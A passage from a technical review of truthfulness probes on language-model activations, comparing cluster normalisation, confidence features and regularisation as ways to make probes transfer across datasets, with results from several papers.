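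- **Labels:** in the four-point example, a single "Alice:" statement with a known label identifies the truth entry. Real activations are noisier, but a few labels can still go a long way. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) selects units inside a model that indicate whether an answer is correct. Selecting them with 30 labelled examples from the test dataset generally gave higher accuracy than using another dataset's full training set.
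- **Unlabelled varied data:** a collection of unlabelled "Alice:" statements reveals that the two entries can disagree, but both columns of the table contain the same two points, so it doesn't reveal which entry is truth. Pairs do. If we put both names in front of the same claim, its truth stays the same, so the entry that doesn't change is the truth entry.
- **An assumption about salience:** if one entry varies much more than the other, a researcher may assume that it represents truth. This would have been wrong in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where the direction that reverses under negation is stronger than the general truth direction.

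Balanced training supplies the first kind of information because its labelled examples include both names. Three other remedies require less effort, and each relies on a different source of information.

### Subtracting the average of each cluster

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) addressed the failure in which CCS is given pairs of texts that call a film review positive or negative, but separates the texts by whether they contain the random word "Banana" or "Shed". Before training, CCS subtracts one average from the activations of all the "positive" texts and another from those of the "negative" texts, which doesn't remove the XOR of the claim (positive or negative) and the random word.

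Laurito and colleagues subtract the averages of smaller groups. They first average the two activations in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so the average contains little information about truth, but it still reflects the random word, which is the same in both. A clustering algorithm then uses these averages to group the pairs, in effect by word. Within each cluster, they rescale the "positive" and "negative" texts separately to mean 0 and variance 1. All "positive" texts that end in "Banana" have the same value of the unwanted XOR, so subtracting their average removes it.

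This raised the average accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% when the prompts contained random words. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. When the prompts instead contained the opinion of a fictional critic, Alice, CCS improved from 56% to 77%. A related method, which classifies pairs by the first principal component of their differences, improved only from 68% to 69% in that test.

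Laurito and colleagues point out that the method does not remove the XOR of the random word and truth. Every cluster contains both true and false claims, so the XOR takes both values within it and remains after the subtraction. The same XOR misleads a truth probe when the word never varies in training.

Cluster normalisation needs no labels, but the distracting feature must vary enough in the training data to form clusters. If every prompt ended in "Banana", the word would create no clusters. Laurito and colleagues used the same distractions in training and testing, so they did not test the method on a held-out shift.

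### Adding features that mean the same in every dataset

Another approach adds information that should keep its meaning when the data changes. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, predicted whether answers by Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B were correct. They combined the 4,096 entries of an activation with four or five numbers computed from the model's output probabilities. For a short answer of $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, two of these numbers are

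$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_n\left(-\log p_n\right).$$

Two of the measures are high when the model gave low probability to its own words. The other two measure how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens. For multiple-choice questions, Ha and Vo used the probabilities of the four options, sorted by size, and a measure of their spread. Their probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so it is not linear.

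They trained on one or two datasets and tested on another, so this tests a held-out shift. The added features raised accuracy in 33 of 36 combinations. The gain averaged about 5 percentage points for short answers and about 1 point for multiple choice. One of the largest gains came from training on TriviaQA and testing on SQuAD with Llama 2 7B, where accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, about the same as for a probe trained on SQuAD itself. AUROC rose less, from 0.73 to 0.79, so part of the improvement came from a better threshold.

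Transfer to and from common-sense questions remained poor. For Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on reading comprehension scored 53% on the common-sense dataset SWAG without the added features and 51% with them. Ha and Vo found that probes trained on SWAG gave these features less weight than usual. If the new features add little to the activations on the training data, training does little to make the probe rely on them, however well they would transfer.

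The remedy depends on confidence relating to correctness in the same way everywhere. This is plausible for a model's mistakes, but a model can assign high probability to a misconception or a deliberate lie. Ha and Vo compared the combined features only with activations alone, so their results don't show whether the activations add anything to the output probabilities after transfer. Orgad and colleagues had found that transferred probes rarely beat a simple score based on these probabilities.

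### Penalising large weights

Regularisation is the easiest remedy, since most software for logistic regression includes it. It adds a penalty such as $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. A feature that varies a lot can separate the labels with a small weight, so the penalty favours these salient features.

Relying on regularisation means assuming that truth is the more salient feature, as the four-point example shows. If the truth entry is twice as large as the XOR entry, a true "Bob:" statement has the activation (2, 1) and a false one (−2, −1), so penalised logistic regression finds a multiple of the direction (2, 1). True and false "Alice:" statements have the activations (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which score 3 and −3, so the probe still works. If the XOR entry is twice as large instead, the direction is (1, 2), and true and false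 "Alice:" statements score −3 and 3, so the probe gets them wrong. A stronger penalty shortens $\theta$ in both cases without changing its direction. A penalty on absolute weights would put all the weight on the larger entry, which would improve the probe in the first case and make it worse in the second.

The penalty is more useful against overfitting. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect whether retrieved documents support an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. The probes read the activations of four models that had not written the answers. With a standard penalty, the probes separated the 15,090 training examples almost perfectly, but their AUROCs were only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data from the same benchmark. Choosing the penalty's strength by cross-validation on the training data raised the test AUROCs to 0.886–0.900. Restricting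 the probes to 512 principal components worked nearly as well.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested only the version with 512 components on a second benchmark, HaluEval. It scored 0.643 to 0.704 on HaluEval's summaries, compared with 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries from the original benchmark. They didn't report how probes without the 512-component limit transferred, so we can't tell whether controlling overfitting improved transfer.

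Cross-validation on narrow data can't show how a penalty affects performance on other data. Kumar used it to pick the penalty strength from four candidates, and these were the probes that did so poorly when the models answered in the style of a pirate or a poet. The probes were already almost perfect on neutral answers, so there was little basis for preferring one strength over another.

Simpler probes have the same limitation. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that strongly penalised logistic regression matched or beat twelve more complicated designs within three datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.952. But the differences of means from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.12. Even with 500 examples from the test dataset to adapt them, the Mistral-7B probes averaged only 0.703. Similarly, in Liu and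 colleagues' cross-task test on Llama 2 7B Chat, a difference of means was only about one point more accurate than logistic regression.

Lee and colleagues attribute the low similarity to different types of hallucination, because two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a similarity of 0.85. But the halves also share a format and a source of wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't rule out features specific to the dataset as the cause. In a small pilot on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from prepared TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had written itself, even though the dataset was the same.

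*The Confidence Manifold* directly compared using a simple probe with using more varied training data. Its probes could use only five directions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on three datasets improved transfer to a held-out fourth in all five instruction-tuned models. For Qwen2-7B, AUROC rose by 0.31 on science questions and by 0.28 on common-sense questions.
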